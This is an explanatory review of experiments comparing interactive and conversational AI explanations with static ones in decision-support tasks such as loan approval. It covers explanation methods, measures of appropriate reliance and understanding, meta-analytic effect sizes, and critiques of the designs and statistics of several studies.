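# Interactive and conversational explanations compared with static explanations: what the experiments show

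## What is being compared, and why interaction was expected to help

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing people how an AI system reached an output. Much of it concerns decision support, where a model makes a prediction and a person decides what to do about it. Medicine, finance and criminal justice all use such systems, and the law often leaves the final decision to the person. The explanation is meant to help that person judge the prediction.

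A static explanation has the same form for every user, and users cannot query or change it. An interactive explanation lets users change inputs, open views or choose questions. A conversational explanation is an interactive explanation in the form of questions and answers, either scripted or free. Researchers have run controlled experiments to test whether interaction improves people's decisions.

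Several of the experiments use lending decisions. Suppose a loan officer sees an application on a screen, with details such as the loan amount and the applicant's income and credit history, and an AI system recommends rejection. The system is right more often than not, but the officer can't tell from the screen whether it is right this time. The officer needs appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This requires discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. An officer who becomes more willing to accept recommendations without gaining any discrimination will also follow more wrong advice, which is called overreliance.

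### The explanation methods

Most of the experiments draw on a small set of explanation methods, each suited to a different question. For a loan-approval experiment, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*) matched common methods to questions a user might have, such as why the model made a prediction, what would change it, and how income generally affects the model's predictions.

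Feature attribution answers the "why" question by scoring how much each input pushed the model towards its prediction. The best-known version, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a toy model uses only income and credit history, and gives the average applicant a 60% chance of repaying. Knowing this applicant's income lowers the estimate to 50%. Knowing the credit history instead lowers it to 40%, and knowing both lowers it to 35%. Income therefore lowers the estimate by 10 points if it is added first and by 5 if it is added after credit history, and SHAP reports the average, 7.5. Credit history lowers it by 20 or 15 points, so its score is 17.5. The two scores add up to the 25 points that separate this applicant from the average one. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be added.

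LIME, another attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model's outputs. The copies closest to the original count most in the fit. The formula's weights are the explanation, and they hold only for this application and others very similar to it.

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the prediction to change. An algorithm searches for a small change that would alter the result. For example, a loan officer might read that the model would have recommended approval for a somewhat smaller loan. Some experiments use a related type of explanation called an anchor, which is a rule listing the facts that keep the prediction the same even if the other facts change.

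A partial dependence plot describes the model as a whole. The software takes a large set of applications, sets the income in all of them to one value, and averages the model's predictions. It repeats this for other incomes and plots the averages as a curve. The curve shows the officer that the model generally favours higher incomes, but not how much income mattered for the applicant on the screen.

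In a what-if query, the officer changes a value, such as the loan amount, and the model returns a new prediction. This provides similar information to a counterfactual, except that the officer has to choose which changes to try and may choose badly.

These methods show how the model behaves but not whether its recommendation is correct, so the officer still has to compare that behaviour with what a sensible lender would do.

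### From a fixed chart to an open conversation

The explanation method and the form of delivery are mostly separate choices. The same SHAP scores can appear in a printed chart, behind a button, or in a chatbot's answer. The table lists the main forms of delivery, roughly from least to most freedom for the user.

| Form of delivery | What the loan officer can do |
|---|---|
| Fixed text or chart | Read it |
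| Explanation dashboard | Point and click to open any of several explanations on demand |
| Adjustable inputs | Change a value in the application and see the new prediction |
| Question menu | Pick a question from a list and read the answer |
| Scripted chat | Move through an exchange of prepared questions and answers |
| Language-model chat | Type any question, and any follow-up, in ordinary words |

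The order is only rough, since a dashboard can contain adjustable inputs and a scripted chat may be little more than a menu of questions. What-if queries also make it impossible to separate the explanation method from its delivery, because they require the user to act. An experiment that compares a fixed attribution chart with what-if queries therefore changes both the information and the interaction, and either could cause a difference between the groups.

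*Human-XAI Interaction* (Chromik and Butz, 2021) reviews 91 publications on explanation interfaces. It adopts a definition in which a static explanation does not change in response to the user, while an interactive one lets the user drill down or ask for another kind of explanation until satisfied. It divides interaction as dialogue into inspection, where people change inputs and watch the outputs, and natural dialogue, where they ask questions in words. Both count as dialogue because the user and the system take turns.

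Experiments differ in what they use as a baseline. In some, it is a single chart of highlighted features. In others, the comparison group can open several explanations at will, which makes the baseline interactive by the definition above. He and colleagues compare their chat interface with a "conventional" dashboard that they also describe as interactive. Their experiment can show what conversation adds to pointing and clicking, but not what interaction adds to a fixed explanation. A finding of "no difference from the baseline" therefore means different things depending on whether the baseline is interactive.

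### The case for dialogue

The theoretical argument for interaction is older than most of the experiments and comes from research on how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed that research for AI developers and argued that they had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that explaining has two stages, in which someone works out the causes of an event and then conveys some of them to a particular listener. The second stage is a conversation and follows the rules of conversation, which require the speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say no more than the listener needs.

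An experiment in Miller's survey shows that people adapt their explanations to the listener. Participants read a police report about George, a young man charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some believed their partner already knew about George's character, and others believed their partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants gave the causes they thought their partner did not know, so their explanations of the same event differed. A fixed chart cannot adapt in this way, so it gives a trainee the same information as a loan officer with twenty years' experience.

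"Why" questions also imply a comparison. An officer who asks why the system rejected an applicant may want to know why it didn't approve the loan, or why it treated this applicant differently from last week's, who had the same income and got the loan. The answers differ, and the designer of a static explanation has to guess which comparison the reader means. Showing everything at once is a poor solution. In another experiment that Miller reports, people predicted a student's grades from the hours the student spent studying, and irrelevant extra facts about the student made their predictions less extreme, as if they gave the useful fact less weight.

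Dialogue can also correct misunderstandings. If the officer misreads an attribution score as a probability, a follow-up question can expose the mistake, but a chart can't correct it. Miller describes work by the philosopher Douglas Walton in which the explainer also questions the listener, to check whether they really understand or only say they do. On Miller's account, dialogue doesn't require speech, since a user can ask a question by manipulating something on the screen and get a picture in reply. The argument therefore covers adjustable inputs as well as chat.

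Findings in psychology are a related reason to expect users to benefit from taking an active part. *The structure and function of explanations* (Lombrozo, 2006) reviews evidence that explanations work by fitting new information into what a person already believes. Students who explain study material to themselves learn more than students who read it twice, especially on problems that go beyond the material. Since people's prior beliefs differ, the most useful explanation presumably differs too.

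This support for dialogue is indirect. Lombrozo sets aside the communicative side of explanation, and the learning benefit is for people who produce an explanation, whereas an officer can click through a menu without producing one. Lombrozo also warns that explanations built on false beliefs can perpetuate error. Miller's argument rests largely on how people explain everyday events to each other, and the early dialogue systems in the survey offer little direct evidence. One of them, Cawsey's EDGE from the early 1990s, was evaluated only anecdotally, with a few people.

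A more practical argument starts from He and colleagues' observation that most methods supply one type of information, while developers, experts and laypeople want different types, so a single method will often miss what a given person needs. A dashboard partly solves this by offering several methods. But the officer then has to know that a question about income in general calls for a partial dependence plot, and many people don't know that or can't put their question into words. A conversation could lead them from the question to the right method.

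### What static explanations had added

The case for dialogue would have had less appeal if static explanations had worked well. On average they did little for accuracy.

To measure the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to compare people who see the AI's prediction with an explanation against people who see the prediction alone. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), the AI's prediction made people more accurate, and adding an explanation had no significant further effect. Alufaisan and colleagues note that if they had compared explained advice only with no advice, they could reasonably but wrongly have credited the explanation with the improvement.

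Two meta-analyses pool such comparisons. Both use the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the spread of individual scores. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found nine usable articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, by 0.59. They did better than people given only the AI's prediction by 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so the data were compatible with a small harm or a modest gain from adding explanations. This second estimate came from 11 experimental conditions and 999 observations.

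In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) tripled the number of articles to 27. The effect size was 0.52 in the comparison with unaided people and 0.09 in the comparison with AI alone, which now included about 7,700 participants. The second effect is small but statistically distinguishable from zero, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled for this comparison, individual accuracy scores typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 amounts to about one percentage point or less.

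Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort its result. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and a non-significant 0.05 in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero. The effect did not differ significantly by type of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

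Schemmer and colleagues count a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, while Haag allows it in the AI-only baseline, yet their figures are nearly the same. Neither figure provides much evidence about interactive explanations. An experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan that compared static and interactive versions appears in both datasets, but it had no AI-only group, so it is included only in the comparison with unaided people.

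Although their average effect is near zero, explanations can help or harm in particular settings. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave domain experts heatmaps along with the AI's predictions. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate was one fifth of the rate with unexplained predictions. Static explanations may work best for experts like these, who can check a highlighted spot against their own knowledge. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, ran a lending pilot with laypeople and explained each recommendation by giving the expected financial outcome of each choice. Participants relied on the AI more, especially when it was wrong, and became worse at telling good recommendations from bad.

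That result suggests one possible reason the average is so small. If an explanation makes people more willing to accept advice whether or not it is correct, their accuracy rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong, so their overall accuracy may barely change.

### The hypothesis under test

Researchers hoped that two-way explanations would work better than static ones by helping people understand the model. He et al. expected a conversational interface to improve understanding of the AI system, and better understanding to support more appropriate reliance on it. Either step can fail while the other holds.

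Interaction has not produced understanding if the officer opens every panel and still cannot predict what the model will do with the next application. The officer may feel well informed anyway, and psychologists call this mismatch between felt and actual understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

A loan officer can understand a model thoroughly and still not know when to rely on it. Suppose the officer knows that the model gives heavy weight to credit history and can easily predict its recommendations. If an applicant's credit record contains a clerical error, that knowledge helps only if the officer also suspects the record. Recognizing a wrong recommendation often depends on facts about lending or the applicant that no explanation of the model supplies.

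Interaction might also change how much people rely on a system without changing their understanding of it, if a responsive system seems more competent. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, starts from the observation that research still lacks clarity on how explanations, users' perceptions and real-world outcomes connect. An experiment that records only the accuracy of final decisions cannot show whether a problem lies in users' understanding or in their reliance on the system, so the more informative experiments measure the two separately.

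## How accuracy, reliance, understanding and time are measured

In most experiments on AI advice, each participant decides every case twice. In a lending experiment, for example, the participant reads an application and decides alone whether to approve the loan. The participant then sees the AI's recommendation, with or without an explanation, and keeps or changes the first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used more than one stage.

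Researchers need the first answer because the final answer alone can't show whether the advice changed the participant's decision. A participant who rejects an application after the AI recommended rejecting it may have followed the AI or meant to reject it anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took the two-stage design from older research on human advisers for this reason. They add that it matters ethically whether an AI's advice led someone into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

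In a yes-or-no decision, the user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them, the user and the AI agree from the start. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out because it is unclear whether a user who agreed with the AI throughout was relying on it. In the other four, the user and the AI first disagree, so only one of them is right. Keeping a wrong first answer when the AI is right is underreliance, and switching from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one is overreliance.

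A two-stage experiment may show less reliance than the same system would produce at work, where a loan officer will often see the recommendation together with the application. Participants in the experiment commit to an answer before they see the recommendation. This may make them think harder about the case, or they may defend their answer.

### The reliance measures

Researchers calculate the common measures as follows. "Accepting" a recommendation means that the final decision matches it.

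| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final decisions ÷ all decisions |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to the AI's answer when the user was first wrong and the AI right ÷ all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right |
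| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | First answers kept when the user was first right and the AI wrong ÷ all cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong |
| Discrimination | (Correct advice accepted ÷ all correct advice) − (wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice) |

Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR as a pair. The agreement and switch fractions measure how much people rely on the AI but not whether they were right to, so Raees and Papangelis separate them from the measures of appropriate reliance. Jakubik and colleagues showed that the same agreement fraction can also occur with a range of accuracies, and that this range is widest when the fraction equals the AI's own accuracy. If the AI is right on seven of ten applications, an officer who follows seven recommendations could be right on all ten or on only four, depending on which seven.

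### A worked example

Suppose a participant judges ten applications and the AI is right on seven. The participant initially disagrees with the AI on five. The AI is right on three of those and the participant on two. They agree on the other five and are right on four of them.

User A switches to the AI's answer whenever the two disagree. User B switches to the AI's answer on one of the three applications where the AI is right, and on neither of the two where it is wrong.

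| Measure | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| Agreement fraction | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Switch fraction | 5/5 | 1/5 |
| RAIR | 3/3 = 1 | 1/3 |
| RSR | 0/2 = 0 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Correct advice accepted | 7/7 | 5/7 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 5/7 − 1/3 ≈ 0.38 |

An experiment that recorded only accuracy would rate these two users as equal. In fact User A has handed the decisions to the AI, while User B mostly relies on personal judgement and misses two chances to correct a mistake. The difference becomes important if the AI gets worse. For yes-or-no decisions,

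accuracy = (share of advice that is correct × share of correct advice accepted) + (share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice rejected).

If the AI were right only half the time, User A's accuracy would fall to 50%. User B's would be about 69%, assuming B kept accepting correct and wrong advice at the same rates as before.

A user who never switches has an accuracy of 6/10, a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. This user's discrimination score is 4/7 − 1/3, or about 0.24, although the advice had no effect on any decision. The score is above zero because the user knows something about lending, so the user's own answers match correct advice more often than wrong advice. An experimenter can remove this effect by looking only at cases where the user and the advice initially disagree. In those cases the acceptance rate is RAIR for correct advice and 1 − RSR for wrong advice, so discrimination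 becomes RAIR + RSR − 1. The new score is 0 for User A, 1/3 for User B and 0 for the user who never switches.

RAIR and RSR are hard to interpret separately, because a user can get a perfect RAIR by always switching to the AI's advice and a perfect RSR by never switching. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR compared with feature-based explanations, so reporting RAIR alone would have made the examples look like a clear improvement.

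Papers also differ in what they count as overreliance. User B accepted one of three wrong recommendations, so B's overreliance rate is one third if following any wrong advice counts. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases where the user abandons a correct answer. B had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, so B's rate under their definition is zero.

### How few cases RSR rests on

RSR counts only the cases in which the AI is wrong and the user was right at first. In the example, the AI is wrong on three of the ten applications, and each user was right at first on two of those, so one different decision would change a user's RSR by 0.5. Some participants will have no usable cases. If a participant has a 60% chance of being right at first on each of the three applications, and these chances are independent, there is a 6% chance that RSR is undefined. The researcher must then drop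 that participant or assign a value.

The loan experiment by He and colleagues used ten cases and an AI with 70% accuracy. The standard deviation of RSR within groups ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, close to the maximum of about 0.5 for a score between 0 and 1. One person's RSR is therefore not very informative, though the average over a group of about 60 people is steadier.

Showing participants more wrong advice helps with this problem but can make the AI seem less reliable than it is. Schemmer and colleagues gave participants 16 hotel reviews to classify as genuine or fake, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half, although its accuracy on the task was 86%. Each participant therefore saw eight pieces of wrong advice, but may have learned to distrust the AI. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, used a similar even split of good and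 poor predictions in their learning phase and acknowledge that it may have skewed how reliable the model seemed.

### Separating discrimination from willingness to accept

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice and how willing they are to accept advice in general. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Across ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI accepted its advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They could somewhat tell correct advice from wrong advice, but they were also reluctant to change their minds.

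The theory uses two formulas, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means a tendency to reject advice, and a negative c means a tendency to accept it. For the two averages above, the formulas give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63.

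Subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong advice from the rate for correct advice gives similar results, but it can mislead when acceptance is very high or very low. Someone with a d′ of 1 and no general tendency to accept or reject advice accepts 69% of correct advice and 31% of wrong advice, a difference of 38 percentage points. If the same person becomes much more accepting while d′ stays at 1, the rates might be 93% and 69%, a difference of only 24 points. However, d′ has no finite value for User A, whose rates are both 100%. Researchers have to apply a correction, and their choice of correction can affect the result when each person makes few decisions. Subtraction is easier to interpret and works for everyone who received both correct and wrong advice.

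*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) applied the same formulas to participants' answers in a word puzzle rather than to whether they accepted advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between interface designs, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before answering "yes" than people without AI help.

A rise in a combined score of appropriate reliance can be just as hard to interpret, because when an AI is right more often than wrong, people can raise the score by accepting more of its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between correct and wrong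 advice. The paper therefore warns against treating the gain as evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from wrong.

All of these measures can be criticized for depending on whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of applications of a certain kind, the officer is right on 70%, and the officer has no reason to doubt the AI in a given case. Following the AI is sensible, but these measures count it as overreliance in the 10% of cases where the AI is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) instead proposes "strategy-graded" reliance. By this standard, reliance is appropriate when the person defers to whichever of the two is expected to perform better.

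*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the human's answer and the AI's. It splits the participants' shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and a loss from following it on the wrong cases. This is fairer than RAIR and RSR to participants who made a reasonable choice that turned out wrong, but it requires an estimate of how likely the human and the AI are to be right in each situation, whereas RAIR and RSR need only the recorded decisions and the correct answers.

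### Testing understanding

Researchers measure understanding by asking people how well they understand a model or by testing them. The usual test is a simulation task, in which participants see new cases and predict the model's outputs. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) gave participants this test before they saw any explanations and again afterwards, when the explanations were no longer available. The first test is important because many models behave roughly as common sense suggests, so someone who expects a lending model to favour high incomes will predict many of its outputs without any explanation.

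A simulation task tests whether participants can predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. A participant who predicts that the model will reject a creditworthy applicant is marked correct if it does. An error identification task asks participants where the model goes wrong, which is closer to what a loan officer needs to know. Kruschel and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about the range of values in which a model made large errors. Each question had six options, so guessing would score about 17%.

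He and colleagues measured understanding less directly. They asked participants which three features had most influenced their own decisions, and scored the answers by how highly those features ranked in the model's SHAP explanation. A participant who understood the model well but disagreed with how it weighted the features would score badly, so this measure partly reflects agreement with the model.

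Ratings are easier to collect than test results, but the two often disagree. In Mindlin and colleagues' experiment, the interactive and static groups differed on the final simulation test but not significantly in how well they said they understood the model. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people rate their understanding highly but do poorly on tests. Ratings of reliance can also differ from behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed it, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Ratings are still useful for predicting whether people will want to use a tool.

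### Time

For someone with many applications to process, the time a tool takes may decide whether it is worth having. Sessions in He and colleagues' experiment averaged 22 minutes without explanations and 62 minutes with a language-model chat. Time per decision is usually more informative, because session totals can include instructions, questionnaires and waiting for replies. Benk and Miller report averages of 28.9 seconds per decision with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds with a tool for exploring the evidence.

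Time is also a confound. If the interactive group understands the model better but spent twice as long studying it, the extra study may be the whole reason. Adjusting for time in the statistical analysis doesn't remove this problem, because the interface causes some of the extra time and the people who choose to stay longest are probably the most motivated. A better design gives some participants a fixed, equal amount of time and lets others take as long as they like. Comparing the fixed-time groups then shows the effect of interaction for equal study, and comparing the groups without a limit shows what people would do in practice.

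### What a fair comparison needs

An experiment that compares interactive with static explanations should meet the following conditions:

- Both groups need access to the same explanation content. Mindlin and colleagues put every kind of answer from their question menu into the static report, so neither group lacked information that the other could get. Equal access doesn't guarantee equal exposure, because menu users see only the answers they open.
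- Researchers should remove the explanation tool from both groups before testing understanding. Otherwise the interactive group may be able to look up the answers. Decisions made with the tool present are worth measuring too, but they answer a different question.
- A third group should see the AI's recommendation without any explanation. If the interactive and static groups perform equally, only this group can show whether both kinds of explanation helped, both did harm or neither had any effect. He and colleagues included such a group. Kruschel and colleagues had no group without assistance and plan to add one.
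- Use of the explanations should be voluntary in both groups or compulsory in both. He and colleagues' scripted chat let users stop only after they had seen at least two different explanations, and a rule like that needs an equivalent in the comparison group. Voluntary use is more realistic, but a null result may then mean only that few people used the tool. Comparing just the keenest users doesn't solve this, since they selected themselves.
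- Researchers should not exclude participants because of anything the explanations could have affected. Mindlin and colleagues removed people who justified their final-test answers with an attribute that was irrelevant to the model. Together with other checks, this reduced the sample from 200 to 107. If one form of explanation made that mistake more likely, the exclusions removed some of its worst results. Attention checks that come before the explanations avoid the problem.
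- The groups must be large enough to detect a plausible effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16/d² people, where d is the standardised mean difference. That is 64 people per group for an effect of 0.5, and nearly 2,000 for an effect of 0.09, which was Haag's average for adding explanations to AI advice. Kruschel and colleagues' 42 participants, split between two groups, could reliably reveal only a difference of nearly 0.9. A non-significant result from groups of that size is compatible with a useful benefit or a real harm, so the confidence interval matters more than the verdict of "no difference".

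## Changing the inputs to learn how a model works

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment in which being able to adjust the inputs helped laypeople understand a model that screens university applicants.

### An admissions model with adjustable inputs

The model sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories: strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept. To build it, Cheng and colleagues invented 100 applicants, each with fifteen attributes, such as test scores and grades, that were consistent with a public university's statistics. Two of the researchers assigned the applicants to the categories by hand. The team then fitted a linear model, which multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

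The researchers recruited 202 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed 199. They assigned participants at random to five groups of about 40. Four groups saw cards that each showed an applicant and the model's decision. Two of these groups had an interactive version, in which they could change any attribute and watch the decision update, while the other two had a static version and could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants. One interactive group and one static group also saw the model's inner workings in a bar chart, which showed how the weighted attributes added up and where the boundaries between categories lay. The fifth group, the control, saw only a list of the attributes the model considers.

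All participants took a twelve-question quiz and earned a bonus for correct answers. In five questions, they predicted the model's decision for an applicant or picked which of three applicants had the best chance. In four others, they chose which change would help an applicant most, such as raising the verbal or the quantitative score on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, from 150 to 165.

Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some attributes in three questions to stop people from relying on common sense. They asked, for example, what effect raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would have. Common sense could still help with the other nine.

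The averages below come from the regression coefficients that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Group | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.8 |
| Static, workings hidden | 5.18 | 4.98 | 5.9 |
| Static, workings shown | 5.97 | 5.00 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.94 | 5.34 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.50 | 5.39 | 11.9 |

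Cheng and colleagues report that interactive users answered 2.06 more questions correctly than static users, rated their understanding 0.51 points higher and took 4.75 minutes longer. These figures are somewhat too large. The regression behind them has a baseline of 4.88 correct answers, which is between the averages of the control group and the static group with hidden workings, so it seems to have pooled those two groups. In the table, interactive users answered 1.76 more questions correctly than static users when the workings were hidden and 1.53 more when they were shown. They rated their understanding just under 0.4 points higher and took a little over four minutes longer.

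The corrected effect on the quiz is still large, roughly 0.8 standard deviations. People who could change the inputs without seeing the model's workings did better than people who saw the workings but couldn't change the inputs. A likely reason is that adjustable inputs let users change one attribute and hold the rest constant, whereas two applicants in a fixed set usually differ in many ways. A linear model also suits this exploration unusually well, because each attribute has the same weight for every applicant, so what a user learns from one applicant applies to all the others. In a more complex model, the effect of a test score might depend on the applicant's grades.

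Showing the model's inner workings raised quiz scores by 0.79 questions for users of the static interface and 0.56 for users of the interactive one. Cheng and colleagues report this effect as 1.09, again apparently because of the pooled baseline. With the smaller figures, the effect is only about twice its standard error, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the effect of interaction. Self-rated understanding hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart revealed how complicated the model was, so people underestimated how well they understood it.

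Trust in the model did not differ significantly between the five groups. Some participants wrote that they were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, and knowing how the model works doesn't answer that objection. The researchers did not measure reliance, because nobody in the experiment used the model's advice to make admissions decisions. Like a simulation task, the quiz tested knowledge of the model's behaviour, so the results can't show whether the interactive users would have been better at spotting bad recommendations. Liu, Lai and Tan later gave adjustable inputs to people making decisions, in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021).

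### Learning the model or looking up the answer

It is also unclear how much the interactive users had learned, because they may have had the tool open during the quiz. Cheng and colleagues' procedure section says that participants explored the interface "and then" completed a survey that tested their understanding, which suggests that they had finished with the tool. But the results section describes the recorded time as spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions", which suggests that they still had it open.

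If users could still see the explanation during the test, those with the interactive version could predict a decision by entering the applicant's details and reading off the answer. When asked which change would help most, they could try each one. Users with the static version could only look for a similar applicant in the fixed set. The difference in scores would then partly measure access to the model, not knowledge of it.

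The scores suggest that most people did not look up most of the answers. Someone who looked up every answer should have scored close to 12, and participants had a financial reason to try, yet the interactive groups averaged about 7. In the version with hidden workings, looking up the answer would also have failed sometimes, because a change can help an applicant without moving them into a higher category.

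However, a minority of interactive users looking up the answers could have produced this result. Static users averaged about 5.6 correct answers. If interactive users had learned no more than static users, but one in four had looked up all twelve answers, the interactive average would have been about 7.2, which is what Cheng and colleagues found. The published results can't rule this out.

Whether users need to remember how the model works depends on what the tool is for. A rejected applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision can keep the tool open and look up the answer. An admissions officer with hundreds of files can't try out changes on every one, so the officer needs to remember enough about the model to recognize which recommendations to check more closely.

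Later researchers have separated the two more carefully. In the *Explanation Navigator* (2026) experiment, participants studied explanations for two sample applicants, in some conditions with a conversational system, and then took the main assessment without that system. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a test in which participants could see the explanation but not the AI's decision, so they had to infer the decision. Neither design measures how useful the tool is when it stays available. Testing people both with and without it would show how much of the benefit comes from each.

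Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Visualization for Fairness in AI Education*, taught business students about disparate impact, a fairness measure that divides the rate of favourable decisions for one group by the rate for another. One version of the lesson used text with simple images, another added a static visualization, and a third let students change the numbers in the visualization and see the measure change. The researchers switched off these controls during the comprehension questions so that students couldn't get the answers by entering the values.

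With the controls off, the three versions did not differ significantly on those questions. On easier questions that repeated the pre-test, both visualizations did better than the text version, but the interactive one did no better than the static one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two visualizations ranged from about -12 to +12 percentage points.

This does not show that Cheng and colleagues' result came from lookup. Yan and colleagues taught a formula, not the behaviour of a particular model, and only 16 of the 122 students in the interactive group used the controls. Even if using them had raised those 16 students' scores by 20 percentage points each, the group's average would have risen by less than three points. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of offering people adjustable inputs than about the effect of using them.

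### An explanation of a student-modelling algorithm

A less favourable result for interaction comes from an experiment on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, an algorithm that teaching software uses to estimate whether a student has mastered a skill. The algorithm starts with an estimate K, the probability that the student already knows the skill. It also uses the probability s that a student who knows the skill slips and answers wrongly, the probability g that a student who doesn't know it guesses correctly, and the probability t that the student learns the skill from one practice problem. After each answer it calculates a revised probability E:

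after a correct answer, E = K(1 − s) ÷ [K(1 − s) + (1 − K)g]

after a wrong answer, E = Ks ÷ [Ks + (1 − K)(1 − g)]

It then allows for learning from the problem itself:

new K = E + (1 − E)t

Suppose K is 0.4, s is 0.1, g is 0.2 and t is 0.3. A correct answer raises the probability to 0.75, and the allowance for learning raises it further to about 0.83. A wrong answer lowers it to 0.08, and the same allowance then raises it to 0.35. The software typically treats a skill as mastered at 0.95, which this student would reach after two correct answers in a row.

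Zhou, Sheng and Howley (2020), in *Assessing Post-hoc Explainability of the BKT Algorithm*, explained this process with animated vials, one for each parameter, that fill a beaker representing mastery. In the interactive version, users could make an imaginary student answer correctly or wrongly, watch the levels change, and answer a practice question with feedback. The static version replaced these features with a few sentences covering the same concepts. The researchers recruited 117 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded those who gave incomplete answers or failed attention checks, which left 40 in the interactive group and 48 in the static group. The attention checks came partway through the final test, so the explanations could have affected who remained in the sample.

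Participants took a test of basic probability before the explanation and a test on the algorithm afterwards. Zhou and colleagues used the first score to predict the second, and defined learning as how many percentage points a person scored above or below the prediction.

| Highest education | Interactive: learning (people) | Static: learning (people) |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 1.86 (6) | 12.00 (5) |
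| Some college | −8.25 (14) | −3.46 (9) |
| Associate degree | −1.88 (4) | 3.95 (6) |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.83 (11) | 0.66 (24) |
| Master's degree | −1.70 (5) | 10.73 (4) |

Across all participants, the static group did about 5 points better, but the difference was not significant. When Zhou and colleagues added education and its interaction with explanation type to the analysis, the static group's advantage became significant (p = 0.03). They concluded that learning from such explanations depends on educational background.

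The figures do not support that conclusion. The significant result can be reproduced from the published means and standard errors by averaging the difference between the versions across the five education levels, with each level weighted equally. The 9 people with master's degrees then count as much as the 35 with bachelor's degrees, for whom the two versions performed almost identically. The result shows at most that the static version did better on this equally weighted average. Zhou and colleagues do not report the separate test needed to determine whether its advantage varied with education. Calculating that test from the same published figures gives a p-value of about 0.6, so chance could easily produce the variation across education levels.

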